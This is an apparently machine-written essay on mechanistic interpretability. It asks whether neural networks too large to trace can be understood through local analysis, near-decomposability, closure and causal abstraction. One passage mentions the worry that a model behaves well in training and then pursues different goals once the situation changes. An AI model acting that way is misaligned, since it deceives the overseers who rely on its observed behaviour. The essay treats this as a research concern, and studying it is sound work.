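# Can a system too complex to trace be understood piece by piece?

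## What it would mean to understand a system nobody can trace

A large neural network is a computer program that multiplies and adds enormous quantities of numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large neural networks called language models. Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reported that the French company Mistral had unveiled a model with a trillion of these numbers in October 2026. Reading them out at one a second, without sleep, would take a person about 31,700 years. A model with seven billion, a modest size by now, would still take 222 years. Tracing how such a model writes a word would be harder than reading its numbers, because each word comes out of billions of multiplications, most of which feed into later ones.

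Anyone who has the program's file can read each number in it exactly and check any single operation, which is simple arithmetic. But no person can trace the whole system, which would mean following its behaviour from cause to effect through every step and every part. The alternative is to take the system apart, explain the pieces one at a time, and combine those explanations into a description of the whole. Biologists and engineers do something like this every day. Whether it can work for a system of this size is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

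### What is inside a neural network

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a finished network, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. The trillion numbers in Mistral's model are its parameters, nearly all of them weights. According to a rough breakdown from the University of New Mexico, about half the parameters in a typical mid-sized language model belong to layers like these. Another 38% or so belong to attention layers, which carry information from one word of the text to another.

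Anyone can trace a very small network with a pencil. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research articles on the insides of neural networks, trained one to compute absolute values (a number's absolute value is the number without its minus sign). The network had three inputs and six neurons, and it ended up spending two neurons on each input x:

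|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This two-neuron network can be understood completely by tracing it. When the input is −3, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 3, so the sum is 3. When the input is 5, they output 5 and 0, so the sum is 5.

A network's weights start out random. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on some task. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. According to Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, people understand the tables of weights, the training procedure and the task, because they wrote the code for all of it, but they don't understand what training produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases don't understand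 the mechanisms that result. Gyges gives the example of a poem about bees that Claude wrote on request. The request explains why Claude wrote a poem, and the training data explain why it had material on bees to draw on, but Gyges cannot say what in the weights produced that particular poem. Describing the network as "just statistics" is accurate but explains very little.

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks do what they do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls it a "strange science". A neural network is a piece of mathematics with every detail on record. Measurements are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and researchers can change any number at any point in the calculation to see what follows. A physicist in the same position would know every particle and force in the universe and be able to move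 single atoms at will. Even so, interpretability researchers mostly don't prove theorems, but observe, guess and try to refute their guesses, much as naturalists do. Physicists look for mathematics to fit what they have observed, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and need observation to make sense of it.

*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that many networks use random numbers and so don't give the same output for the same input. This could complicate perfect repetition, but in language models the randomness mostly enters after the network has finished. The network turns a text into a list of probabilities for the next token, and the software around it then uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A researcher who wants the same pick twice can fix the random seed.

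This report uses three more terms. Local analysis explains one part of a system, or a small group of parts, by what it receives and what it passes on, as in the account of the two absolute-value neurons. A macro-description summarises the whole in a few large-scale quantities or concepts and leaves out the parts, as when we describe a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than its molecules. Emergence is behaviour of a whole that no part shows on its own and that is hard to predict from the parts. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see neural networks this way. In their view, the low-level facts determine everything a network does, but some of its behaviour is not apparent to someone who studies only those facts.

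### Three standards of understanding

The least demanding standard for understanding a system is being able to predict its behavior in the usual cases. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats accurate prediction as the most direct evidence of understanding, but defines understanding as having a mental model that reflects the subject's structure and helps its owner both predict and compress the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also puts understanding above mere prediction. In its example, Tycho Brahe could forecast where Mars would be by interpolating between his years of planetary records, which gave him some understanding, but very little. Newton had more because he could derive the planets' elliptical orbits from a law of force, though even he could not fully explain why the force followed that law.

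Neural network research has had successes like Brahe's. Its scaling laws are curves that relate a model's average error to the amount of data and computing power used to train it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these laws have held across many orders of magnitude. Developers can extend them to models larger than any yet built. But the same paper says that theory often cannot specify in advance under what conditions a network will stay reliable.

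A harder standard is being able to answer any particular question about the system when somebody asks it, such as why the model named the wrong city, or whether it would have done so if the question had been in French. Nobody has to hold the whole system in mind for this, as long as there is a dependable way to find the answer in the details. Programmers are roughly in that position. They don't think in machine instructions, but with enough effort they can translate a claim about a program into those instructions and check it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay on the field's long-term aims by one of its founders, wants a similar foundation for neural networks. For Sharkey and colleagues, who set a similarly high standard, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other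 practical goal.

The hardest standard is assurance, which means ruling out that anything important was missed. Olah would eventually like to make claims such as "a model will never lie". He concedes that such claims are rare in machine learning, because its results are normally averages over some range of inputs. Prediction in the usual cases requires a low chance of a wrong forecast on an input drawn at random from the mix a system ordinarily meets, while assurance requires that no input, ordinary or not, makes the system do the forbidden thing.

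According to *AI and World Models*, passing a test case shows only that the network passes that case. This is too strong for the usual cases, since a large random sample does give some evidence about how the network will do on the next case drawn from the same mix. But it is right about claims that a network will never do something, which testing cannot establish.

Being able to answer questions on demand isn't enough either, because somebody has to think of the questions. Olah (2021) separated the safety problems that developers can anticipate from "the things we didn't think to test for" in *Interpretability*, an earlier note written for a funder's call for research proposals. As a remedy, Elhage and colleagues had in mind a complete list of a network's features, meaning every property of the input that the network represents in its activity. With that list, researchers could begin to say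 that certain kinds of mechanism occur nowhere in the network.

A bug in an ordinary spreadsheet shows how the standards differ. In September 2007, it came to light that Excel 2007 displayed 100,000 when anyone typed =850*77.1. The correct answer is 65,535. Excel had calculated it properly, as Microsoft's David Gainer explained in BetaNews' *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* (2007), and a second cell that doubled the first showed the correct result, 131,070. The fault was in the step that turns a stored number into digits on the screen. It occurred in 12 specific cases, according to Microsoft's *Fix for issue in Excel 2007 involving calculation of numbers around 65,535* (2007). Computers store 77.1 only approximately, so the product differed very slightly from 65,535 and was one of the twelve. Excel can store 9.214 × 10^18 different numbers, by Gainer's count, so a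 tester trying a million a second at random would have needed about 24,000 years on average to find one that displayed wrongly.

Excel's users could predict its output in the usual cases, because it showed the correct answer. Once somebody had asked about 850 times 77.1, Microsoft's engineers could find the cause of the wrong answer, because people had written the program and could read it. But Excel failed on assurance, since anyone who had sworn before that September that it contained no such fault would have been wrong, however many correct results they had seen.

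The programmer Joel Spolsky, on his blog Joel on Software (2007), thought the bug hardly mattered and called the chance of meeting it in real calculations microscopic. He was probably right about the odds, although people multiply prices by quantities, not numbers picked at random from nine quintillion. The odds also don't measure how much damage one wrong cell can do in an important spreadsheet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how much understanding is enough depends on what somebody wants it for. A rough explanation is enough for someone making a crude change to a model's behaviour, but not for someone who has to guarantee its performance.

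### The argument for understanding without tracing

The hope that people can understand a system piece by piece comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Local analysis can explain each part of the system.
2. The local explanations combine, through layers of macro-description, into an account of the whole.
3. Whatever that account leaves over is small or harmless.

Therefore people can understand the system, although nobody can trace it.

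Olah's work follows the same pattern. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he proposes starting from tiny portions of a network and working outward, slowly and rigorously, to larger ones. *Interpretability Dreams* likens the small-scale work to the anatomy of little veins, and asks whether a network might also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. His 2021 note contains a more exact version, modelled on proof by induction. Suppose someone has a theory of what every neuron does. To check it, they assume the theory is right about one layer and confirm that the weights then produce what it says about the next. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the output. Each check is local, but together they cover the whole network. Olah adds that the plan assumes humans can understand every feature, and that this assumption is "doing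 a lot of work".

Premise 1 would be doubtful if no way of dividing the system yielded parts that could be explained separately. The obvious divisions already work poorly. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, often do too, and some of what a language model represents may be spread over several layers. This is evidence against using neurons, heads or layers as the parts to study. It would be evidence against the premise only if other divisions also failed, or if explaining any one part kept requiring facts about all the others.

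The clearest counterexample to premise 2 would be a network whose parts had all been explained correctly, but whose combined explanations still predicted the wrong behaviour. The premise could also fail if the explanations were all true but added up to nothing shorter than the network. *AI and World Models* predicts that any theory of a large network will be "a vast, unstructured catalogue of facts", and doubts that even a future superintelligence could do better. Gyges suggests a possible reason: if training removes all waste, the only correct explanation of the system may be the system itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the difficulty can be overcome, but they too allow that low-level explanations may not turn into higher-level ones. They compare this to physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the laws of particles. Olah is betting that the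 features will turn out to be organised, which would help because people can find their way around a database with a great many entries if it has a structure.

Premise 3 contains two claims, and evidence against one may not refute the other. The explanation "it does arithmetic" left out only a tiny part of Excel's behaviour. To show that a remainder is harmful, someone would have to find important behaviour that the explanation left out. Safety researchers worry especially about a model that behaves well throughout training and then pursues different goals once the situation changes. An explanation based on ordinary cases could account for nearly everything such a model does but miss the behaviour its users most needed to know about.

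How much a piece-by-piece account has to explain depends on the standard of understanding. If the aim is to predict what the system usually does, some of it can stay unexplained as long as that part rarely affects its behavior. Assurance requires knowing something about the unexplained part too, which is difficult because nobody has explained it yet.

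## When a system can be taken apart and studied piece by piece

We can explain a system piece by piece only if it has pieces we can study separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) worked out when a system has such pieces. He had noticed that most complex systems are hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems, and so on. For example, cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, but no cell has to control another.

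Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why hierarchies are so common. Both make watches of 1,000 parts and have to put down their work when a customer telephones. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten blocks into a larger block, and joins ten of those into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only his work on the block he is assembling.

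Suppose the phone rings with probability p while a watchmaker is adding any one part. To add n parts in a row without a call, he will have to place this many parts on average:

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

If p, the chance of a phone call at each part, is one in a hundred, Tempus places about 2.3 million parts for each watch he finishes. Hora has to complete 111 blocks of ten, counting the larger blocks and the watch itself, which takes about 1,170 placements. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long as Hora. The formula used here gives about 2,000 times, which is still enough for Tempus to lose his shop. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per thousand parts, Tempus does only about 54% more work than Hora.

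The watchmaker story is about evolution. Nature has no watchmaker, but when parts that meet by chance form something stable, later combinations can build on it. Simon didn't treat his numbers as serious biological estimates. He used them only to show that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. On his account, hierarchies are common because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve.

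This is a reason to expect separate parts in a brain, but a weaker reason to expect them in a neural network. Tempus's method would work well enough for building one, because a half-trained network doesn't fall apart when work stops. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, and a developer can save them, stop, and resume a week later with nothing lost. Training does favour mechanisms that reduce the error while they are still half built, which is a little like Hora's stable blocks.

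### Strong links inside, weak links between

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than the interactions between them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through aggregates such as their averages.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will reach the same temperature after a few hours, and from then on one thermometer per room is enough. The rooms still differ from each other at that point, but after a few days the whole building is at one temperature.

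The smallest building of this kind has four cells in two pairs. Cells 1 and 2 share one room, and cells 3 and 4 share the other. Heat flows between two cells at a rate equal to their coupling multiplied by the difference in their temperatures. The coupling is 1 inside a pair and c between any two cells of different pairs, so the temperature of cell 1 changes at this rate:

dT₁/dt = (T₂ − T₁) + c(T₃ − T₁) + c(T₄ − T₁)

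Cell 2 has the same equation with T₁ and T₂ swapped. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes T₃ and T₄, and leaves an equation for the difference inside the pair, D = T₁ − T₂:

dD/dt = −(2 + 2c)D

Averaging the two equations, and doing the same for the other pair, gives an equation for the gap G between the pairs' average temperatures:

dG/dt = −4cG

Both differences shrink exponentially. If c is 0.01, the difference inside a pair decays at a rate of 2.02 and the gap between the averages at a rate of 0.04. After two units of time, a 20-degree difference inside a pair has shrunk to about a third of a degree, while a 20-degree gap between the averages is still 18.5 degrees. We can therefore study each pair alone for the first unit or two, then treat each pair as a single object with one temperature for the next fifty.

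| Coupling between pairs (c) | Decay rate inside a pair | Decay rate between the averages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

When all the couplings are 1, both rates are 4, so there is never a time when the cells in each pair agree but the pairs still differ. There is also no longer a reason to pair cell 1 with cell 2 rather than with cell 3, because all the walls are alike.

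The equations are this simple because every cell touches both cells of the other pair equally. Suppose instead that the pairs touch only at one wall, between cells 1 and 3, with a coupling of 0.04. The average of the first pair then changes at a rate of 0.02(T₃ − T₁), which depends on two particular cells rather than on the pair averages. But the cells within each pair soon differ by only about 2% of the gap between cells 1 and 3, so the averages still predict the flow of heat almost as well.

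Simon pointed out that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but such systems are far from rare in nature. Some systems, such as economies, fit the description only in part. Most prices depend mainly on a few other prices, but consumers buy from nearly every industry and so tie them all together.

Simon also suspected that nearly decomposable systems seem more common than they are. If some complex systems aren't hierarchical, people may fail to notice or understand them, because the calculations needed to analyze them would be beyond anyone's memory. He thought evolution was at least half of the reason nearly decomposable systems seem common, and left the rest open. He also allowed, as Gyges later did for neural networks, that a structure may be its own simplest description, which happens if no part can be inferred from any other.

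### Sums, circuits and evolved systems

Besides weak coupling, a large system can be manageable because its averages are predictable. *Science and Complexity* (Weaver, 1948) illustrates this with a billiard table. Nineteenth-century mechanics was enough to predict the path of one ball and, with more difficulty, of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, the work becomes impractical. With millions of balls on a very large table, it becomes easy again if the questions are about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Similarly, a life insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die in a year without knowing when any particular customer will die.

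Weaver, who worked at the Rockefeller Foundation, called this disorganized complexity. The averages work because the balls move haphazardly. If somebody lined them up and sent them along parallel paths, they would never collide, and the statistics would be wrong. Weaver's other kind, organized complexity, also involves many variables, but they are related in an orderly way that affects the outcome. His examples include the price of wheat, the ageing of an organism and why an evening primrose opens when it does. He thought science had hardly begun on such problems and had to learn to deal with them within fifty years.

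A neural network changes from one kind of system to the other as it learns. Before training, averages describe its random weights fairly well. After training, it works as a language model because of the particular arrangement of its weights. Shuffling them would leave every average unchanged, but the network would no longer work as a language model.

Shuffling is also one of the tests that the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed for deciding whether a whole is merely the sum of its parts. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats emergence as the failure of one or more of four conditions. If a property of the whole meets all four, it is a mere aggregate:

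1. The property stays the same when somebody rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones.
2. Adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property but not its kind.
3. The property stays the same when somebody divides the system into parts in a different way and puts it back together.
4. The parts don't help or hinder each other in producing the property.

Mass passes, as conserved quantities in physics generally do, but volume doesn't, because salt and water take up less room after the salt dissolves. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, warns that many other properties seem to pass only because people forget the assumptions they have made. One of his cases is a chain of amplifiers. Two amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2 and by 5 give ten times the input in either order, provided neither reaches its output limit. Suppose the fivefold one cannot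 put out more than 10 volts, and the input is 3 volts. The signal comes out at 10 volts if it goes through the doubling amplifier first, and at 20 if it goes through the fivefold one first. In neural networks, the ReLU rule similarly makes the order of operations matter by cutting off negative sums.

A whole that fails these conditions can still be completely explained in terms of its parts. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor, connected in the right way to a voltage source, make an oscillator. None of them oscillates alone, but an engineer who knows their properties and the wiring can calculate the frequency. Wimsatt borrows a distinction between three kinds of system from the ecologist Richard Levins. In an aggregate system, such as a heap of sand considered only for its weight, the arrangement makes no difference. In a composed system, such as the oscillator, the arrangement matters, but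 each part behaves as it would if tested separately. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard to identify the relevant ones.

Whether a trained network is composed or evolved depends on what counts as a part. A neuron applies the same formula whether it is alone or among billions, so a network is a composed system if its parts are neurons. But training sets all the neurons' weights together, so any group of neurons that does a recognisable job has developed with the rest of the network, like the parts of an evolved system. Studying neurons in isolation is easy and exact, but it doesn't reveal which groups to study.

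### Whether understanding composes

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that combining pieces people can interpret doesn't necessarily produce a system they can interpret. He knows how a transistor works and how to wire transistors into a processor and memory. He can write machine code for that processor, write a compiler that translates a language like Python into machine code, and program and train a neural network in Python. He therefore understands every piece the network is built from and how the pieces connect, but he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network.

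Wentworth applies this to plans to divide a network among, say, ten thousand researchers who each explain one small circuit. The more pieces there are, the more of the difficulty lies in combining them. He similarly argues that he could watch a single logic gate while a program runs and confirm that it does nothing suspicious, but that checking every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

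One reply is that understanding one level of a system lets people build the next one up. Somebody who knows how transistors behave can stop thinking about them and study how they combine into memory. Another reply is that people build systems such as semiconductor factories and the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code, from pieces they can understand. They still understand the result, at least well enough to run and repair it.

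Both replies are right about every item on Wentworth's list except the last, the trained network. Engineers designed logic gates so that their users could ignore transistors, and programming languages so that programmers could ignore gates. Nobody designed the network this way. Nothing in gradient descent requires the weights to form layers that a reader could study one at a time, although they may have done so anyway. Wentworth's example shows that correct explanations of the smallest parts aren't enough, since the layers in between must also exist and somebody has to find them, but it doesn't refute the hope that local explanations combine through layers of macro-description. Researchers have since tested this on trained networks by checking whether the explained parts together account for the behaviour of the whole.

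The programmer Nelson Elhage, who later worked on the absolute-value network, has written both for and against understanding software in layers. In *Computers can be understood*, an essay on his blog Made of Bugs, he argues that a determined person can find the answer to essentially any question about a computer. A web application runs in a browser, which runs on an operating system, which runs on a processor. No one understands all of these layers in full, but a person can understand every layer roughly and any one layer as deeply as a problem requires. Engineers who worked on the Solaris operating system told him that they aimed to find the cause of every crash from a single crash report.

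The hardest bugs involve several layers at once. Elhage once traced a fault in his desktop computer to a single bit that had flipped in memory. To understand it, he had to know how software libraries, the core of the operating system, the file system and the hardware work and how they affect each other. Such bugs often come from a leaky abstraction, a macro-description that fails in some cases because details it leaves out affect the outcome. A programmer who can examine the layer below will usually find the omitted detail.

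A week later Elhage wrote about systems where this approach had worked badly for him. Some could be understood, but the effort wasn't worthwhile. Websites receive many strange error reports from visitors with outdated browsers or faulty extensions. An engineer can explain most of these errors individually, but new ones arrive faster than she can explain them, so it works better to count them and investigate the common ones. In services that run on many machines, he had spent long hours working out why a particular database crashed, when it was usually more useful to make the service survive the crash of any machine.

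Years of hurried changes can leave a large program with no clear layers or consistent design. Programmers call this a "big ball of mud." Its features depend on particular interactions between distant parts of the code. In Simon's terms, the links between subsystems have become about as strong as the links inside them. Elhage advises measuring what such a program does while it runs and checking any theory about it before relying on it.

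He had the most trouble with a neural network that he was training to play the video game Pong, using about 200 lines of his own code. The network would improve for a while, and then its parameters would grow towards infinity. He spent months, on and off, recording more and more of what happened inside it, hoping to find when something first went wrong. He found the bug mostly by accident. The code was supplying the game's frames one step out of line, but the network had still learned from them, which hid the fault for a long time. The faulty line was in ordinary, readable code, but its effects appeared in a network that had adapted to it.

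### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In software, somebody usually knows what the layers are. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, examined what happens when researchers start from the parts and have to discover the layers themselves. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood completely, so they could compare the results with the right answer.

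The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Another team had dissolved the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors were connected. A simulation built from this wiring diagram was accurate enough to run old games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They could record the state of every transistor and wire at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

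Neuroscientists often learn about a brain area by seeing what an animal can't do after that area is damaged. The equivalent in neural network research is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it stuck on, and then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. For another 200 transistors, the damage stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Damaging any of the rest, a little under half, made no difference.

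The chip's transistors belong to simple devices such as adders, which any program can use, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong. Presumably some games depend on a particular operation before their first frame and others don't. The test could also miss transistors that a game needs only after its first frame.

The other methods also found patterns, but few that explained anything. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as neurons in a visual area might, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for working out how regions influence one another got some connections right and missed others. Another method compressed the activity of all the transistors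 into six underlying signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock, which synchronizes its parts, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both the clock and the read-write signal are real and important, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

None of these methods produced the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction switches on other units, such as the one that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

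Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and for this chip they are right, because a piecewise explanation exists and undergraduates learn it. Their damage experiment tested what a single transistor contributes to a whole game, skipping all the layers in between. A local analysis would have examined what the transistor receives and what it passes on, which in this case would have led to a gate and then to an adder. Simon illustrates the difference with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trial and error takes about fifty billion billion attempts, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Testing one adder would provide partial information, as a click does, whereas checking whether Donkey Kong starts is like testing the whole combination at once.

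The improvements that Jonas and Kording suggest are mostly ways to confirm that one part has been understood before the rest is. Researchers could make the chip repeat one arithmetic operation, so that damaging a transistor would affect only that operation. They could use methods that look for hierarchy, or compare several processors. They could also look for adders, if they knew that processors have them. This last suggestion helps least with an unfamiliar system, because it requires already knowing one of the middle layers. The designers of the 6502 built those layers in and could have described them.

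The study therefore does not rule out understanding a system piece by piece when its layers are well separated, but it does not show that a system nobody designed would have such layers, or that researchers could find them. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on processors before trusting them on brains. If a method fails on a processor with 3,510 identical switches and a complete record of its wiring, there is no obvious reason to trust it on a neural network with a trillion weights.

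## What makes a higher-level description valid

Engineers describe the 6502 chip in layers of gates, adders and instructions, but anyone can make up other layers. For example, someone could divide the chip into left and right halves and describe each by the share of its transistors that are on. The engineers' description is better because someone who knows the current instruction and the contents of the registers and memory can work out their next contents without tracking the transistors. The share of transistors that are on now is almost no help in predicting the share a moment later.

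Both descriptions start with a coarse-graining, which is a rule that maps many detailed states of a system onto one state of a macro-description. There are two ways to find the description's next state. One is to run the system in full detail for one step and then apply the rule. The other is to apply the rule first and then run the macro-description for one step. If x is a detailed state, F is one step of the system, G is one step of the macro-description and f is the rule, a valid description satisfies this equation for every x:

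f(F(x)) = G(f(x))

Mathematicians say the two routes commute if they always end in the same place. If the system is random, both routes have to give the same probabilities.

### A process with four states

Suppose a process jumps at random between four states, and someone groups states 1 and 2 as A and states 3 and 4 as B. At each step, the process moves to B with probability 0.2 if it is in state 1 or 2, and to A with probability 0.1 if it is in state 3 or 4. If it starts in state 1 or 2, its chance of being in A after two steps is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, whether calculated from all four states or from A and B alone. The two-state description is exact because both states in a group have the same chance of moving to the other group, however often the process jumps between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4.

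If the process instead moves to B with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.3 from state 2, the two-state description still needs a single probability for leaving A, but no number is right for both states. The next step depends on which state the process is in, and the rule discards that detail. This makes the description a leaky abstraction, like the ones Nelson Elhage ran into in software.

Whether an observer who sees only A and B will notice the leak depends on what happens inside A. Suppose the process enters A at state 1 or 2 with equal chances and stays in that state until it leaves A. Its chance of leaving on the next step averages 0.2 when it arrives. But the process tends to leave sooner from state 2, so after ten steps in A it is probably in state 1, and its chance of leaving has fallen to about 0.115. The observer can see this pattern and can partly repair the leak by recording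 how long the process has been in A.

The leak is harder to find if every step that ends in A is equally likely to land on state 1 or state 2. The chance of leaving A is then 0.2 after any sequence of As and Bs, so an observer never sees anything wrong. The leak shows only when somebody puts the process in state 1, where the chance of leaving A is 0.1. A description can therefore fit everything an observer has seen and still fail when somebody intervenes.

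### Three kinds of closure

A higher-level description is closed if knowing the lower-level details would not help predict its future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of closure, using software as its model. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

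Informational closure is about prediction. If X is the detailed process and Z is the macro-description, it requires that

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The difference between the two sides measures the leak. In the four-state process with the hidden leak, someone who knows only that the process is in A has 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether it will leave at the next step. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) Someone who knows the exact state has 0.675 bits on average, so the leak is 0.047 bits. That is small, although the two-state description gives twice the correct chance of leaving when the process is in state 1.

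Causal closure concerns control, and it requires every detail that affects the future of the macro-description to be visible in the macro-description itself. Rosas and colleagues make this exact by sorting histories into classes that give the same odds for the future As and Bs, once for histories of As and Bs and once for detailed histories. The description is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one. They don't match in the process with the hidden leak, because the histories of As and Bs fall into two classes and the detailed histories into three: those that end in state 1, those that end in state 2, and the rest.

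A macro-description is computationally closed only if you can get its best theory just by merging some classes in the best theory of the detailed process. The process with the hidden leak meets this requirement, since merging states 1 and 2 gives A.

| Chance of moving to B from state 1 and from state 2 | Movement inside A | Informational and causal closure | Computational closure |
|---|---|---|---|
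| 0.2 and 0.2 | Any | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Equal chances of 1 and 2 after every step | No | Yes |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | None between 1 and 2 | No | No |

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If the rule uses only the system's present state, these two forms of closure also guarantee computational closure, but the reverse isn't true. The link between prediction and control is certain only if the detailed record leaves nothing out. Recordings from neural networks can meet this condition, but those from brains rarely do.

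One of the paper's examples is a gas of 40 molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random has a fixed chance of crossing to the other chamber. If the left chamber contains 12 molecules, the chance that the chosen molecule is on the left is 12 in 40, whichever 12 they are. The number of molecules on the left is therefore a closed description. It has 41 states, whereas the detailed description has about 1.1 trillion.

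The pair averages in Simon's four-cell building pass the commuting test, but only approximately if the pairs touch at just one wall. Flocks of birds and some cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by the same rule) also have useful large-scale descriptions. But a description can pass the test without being useful. For example, one that gives every state of a system the same label passes perfectly for any system, because the label never changes.

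### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers often want a higher-level description of a neural network in the form of an algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". A network and an algorithm can agree on every output and still work differently inside, so researchers intervene on both and compare the results. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, which requires a simple causal model to match a detailed one under interventions as well as observation.

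*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) also requires two routes to give the same outcome. A researcher can intervene on the detailed model and translate the outcome into the terms of the simple one, or translate the intervention first and carry it out in the simple model. In the paper's example, 99 voters decide on a proposal after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A simple model with three group totals and a winner correctly predicts the effect of running either advertisement. But it has no clear equivalent of making voter 3 vote yes, so the two models match only for a stated set of interventions.

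Beckers and Halpern thought an earlier definition of abstraction was too broad, partly because a convenient choice of probabilities could hide important differences. The equal chances of states 1 and 2 hide such differences in the four-state process. They expected a stricter version, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It divides the detailed variables into separate groups and matches each group to one variable of the simple model.

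*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a higher-level description matches a network using interchange interventions, which replace an internal value in the network's run on one input with the corresponding value from its run on another. In one example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores their sum at some location L, and then adds the third.

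1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations at L. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activations at L with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Its stored sum becomes 9, and adding the third number gives 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis passes this test. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use L, an output of 9 that L holds only one of the first two numbers, and an output of 15 that L holds the sum of all three. One success could be a coincidence, so the hypothesis has to hold for every ordered pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 possible inputs, and therefore a million ordered pairs.

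An older method, probing, trains a small model to read a piece of information from the activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses, whereas a successful swap shows that changing the activations at L changes the output in the predicted way. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model, to judge how pairs of logically complicated sentences are related, then tested it with interchange interventions. BERT was right 88% of the time, and the swaps showed that it had learned part of the logical structure used to generate the correct answers. An older type of network was right 46% of the time, and the swaps revealed no such structure in it.

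In most trained networks, a value like the sum doesn't have neurons of its own. If one neuron's activation is p + q and another's is p − q, neither activation equals p, but half their total does. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations into new coordinates. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the procedure as transforming the activations, swapping values in the new coordinates, and then transforming back.

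Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network that needed such a map. It had learned to tell whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were the same within both pairs or different within both. Researchers could not find the expected algorithm in any group of neurons, but they found it after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

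### When any network matches any algorithm

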